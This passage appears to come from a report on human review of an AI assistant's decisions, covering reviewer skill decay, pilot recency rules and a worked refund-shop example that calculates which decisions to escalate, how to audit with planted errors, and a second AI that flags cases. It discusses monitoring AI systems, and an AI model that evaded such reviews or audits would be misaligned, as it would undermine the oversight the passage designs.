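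Reviewers may also need practice without AI. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model a company whose staff work with an automated checker. With a very good checker, staff catch 99.3% of errors while it works, but the company stops paying for practice, and staff catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%. The model's settings are invented, but it shows how a company can sensibly save money on practice and be left with a poor backup.

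Regulators in some industries require regular practice. American airline pilots must make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did. None of the evidence Gan and Gan collected shows directly that practice preserves the ability to catch an AI's errors. A clinic could test this by having some nurses write some of their replies without AI each week, then comparing the share of AI errors they catch with the share caught by colleagues who always use it.

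### A worked example: refunds

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. An AI assistant reads each request, the order record and the returns policy, then grants or refuses the refund. An ordinary program blocks any payment that exceeds the original price or repeats an earlier refund. The shop must decide which of the assistant's decisions a person should review before they take effect.

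The escalation rule described earlier assumes that the reviewer is always right. For a fallible reviewer, the value of reviewing a case is

value = pcL − (1 − p)fM − r

where p is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate, f the false-correction rate, L the loss from an AI error, M the loss from a false correction and r the cost of the review. In this invented example, reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 1% of correct decisions, and a four-minute review costs $2. A false correction costs $50 if it turns a refusal into a refund and $80 otherwise.

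| AI's decision | Cases a month | Error rate | Loss per error | Value of review per case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $50 | 7,000 | 2% | $30 | −$2.42 | Automatic |
| Refund of $50 to $300 | 1,500 | 3% | $150 | −$0.08 | Automatic for now |
| Refund above $300 | 300 | 3% | $600 | $8.02 | Escalate |
| Refusal | 1,000 | 8% | $80 | $1.38 | Escalate |
| Any decision where records conflict | 200 | 20% | $200 | $21.36 | Escalate |

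Having people review 1,500 cases would take 100 hours a month and reduce the number of wrong decisions from 314 to about 250. Reviewing every case would reduce it to about 222 but take another 567 hours. If the heavier workload lowered the catch rate to 50%, about 254 wrong decisions would remain, slightly more than if people reviewed only the 1,500 cases.

The escalated cases need different kinds of review. For refusals, the screen should link to the relevant clause of the returns policy and list the assistant's assumptions, and overruling the assistant should take no more clicks than agreeing with it. Where records conflict, the assistant is right only 80% of the time, so the shop could have a person decide without seeing the assistant's answer, then send the case to a colleague if the two answers differ.

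A second AI could list the facts in each customer's message and check that the assistant has dealt with them. It should be able to escalate a case but not change the decision. If a customer mentions that a $25 charger caught fire, refunding it may be correct, but a person still needs to read the message.

Each month, the shop would audit 300 random refunds from each of the two automatic groups. It would also plant 25 wrong refusals, with varied types of mistake, among the cases reviewers see, and recheck a sample of the decisions reviewers changed. After four months, it would know the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points. The following results would justify a different split, if everything else stayed the same.

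| Measurement | Assumed value | Result that would change the split |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors in refunds of $50 to $300 | 3% | Above 3.1%, escalate them |
| Time per review | 4 minutes | Below 3.8 minutes, escalate refunds of $50 to $300 |
| AI errors in refusals | 8% | Below 5.2%, stop reviewing refusals, unless a law requires it |
| Catch rate on refusals | 60% | Below 38%, improve the review or stop it |

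Reviewers who caught only 25% to 35% of errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, would not be worth their cost on refusals.

One audit can't show whether review would help with refunds of $50 to $300. If the shop found nine errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could be from about 1.5% to 5.6%. The shop would learn more by randomly sending half of these refunds to reviewers for a few months and having auditors count the wrong decisions in both halves. It would have to measure these rates again after a major update to the assistant.
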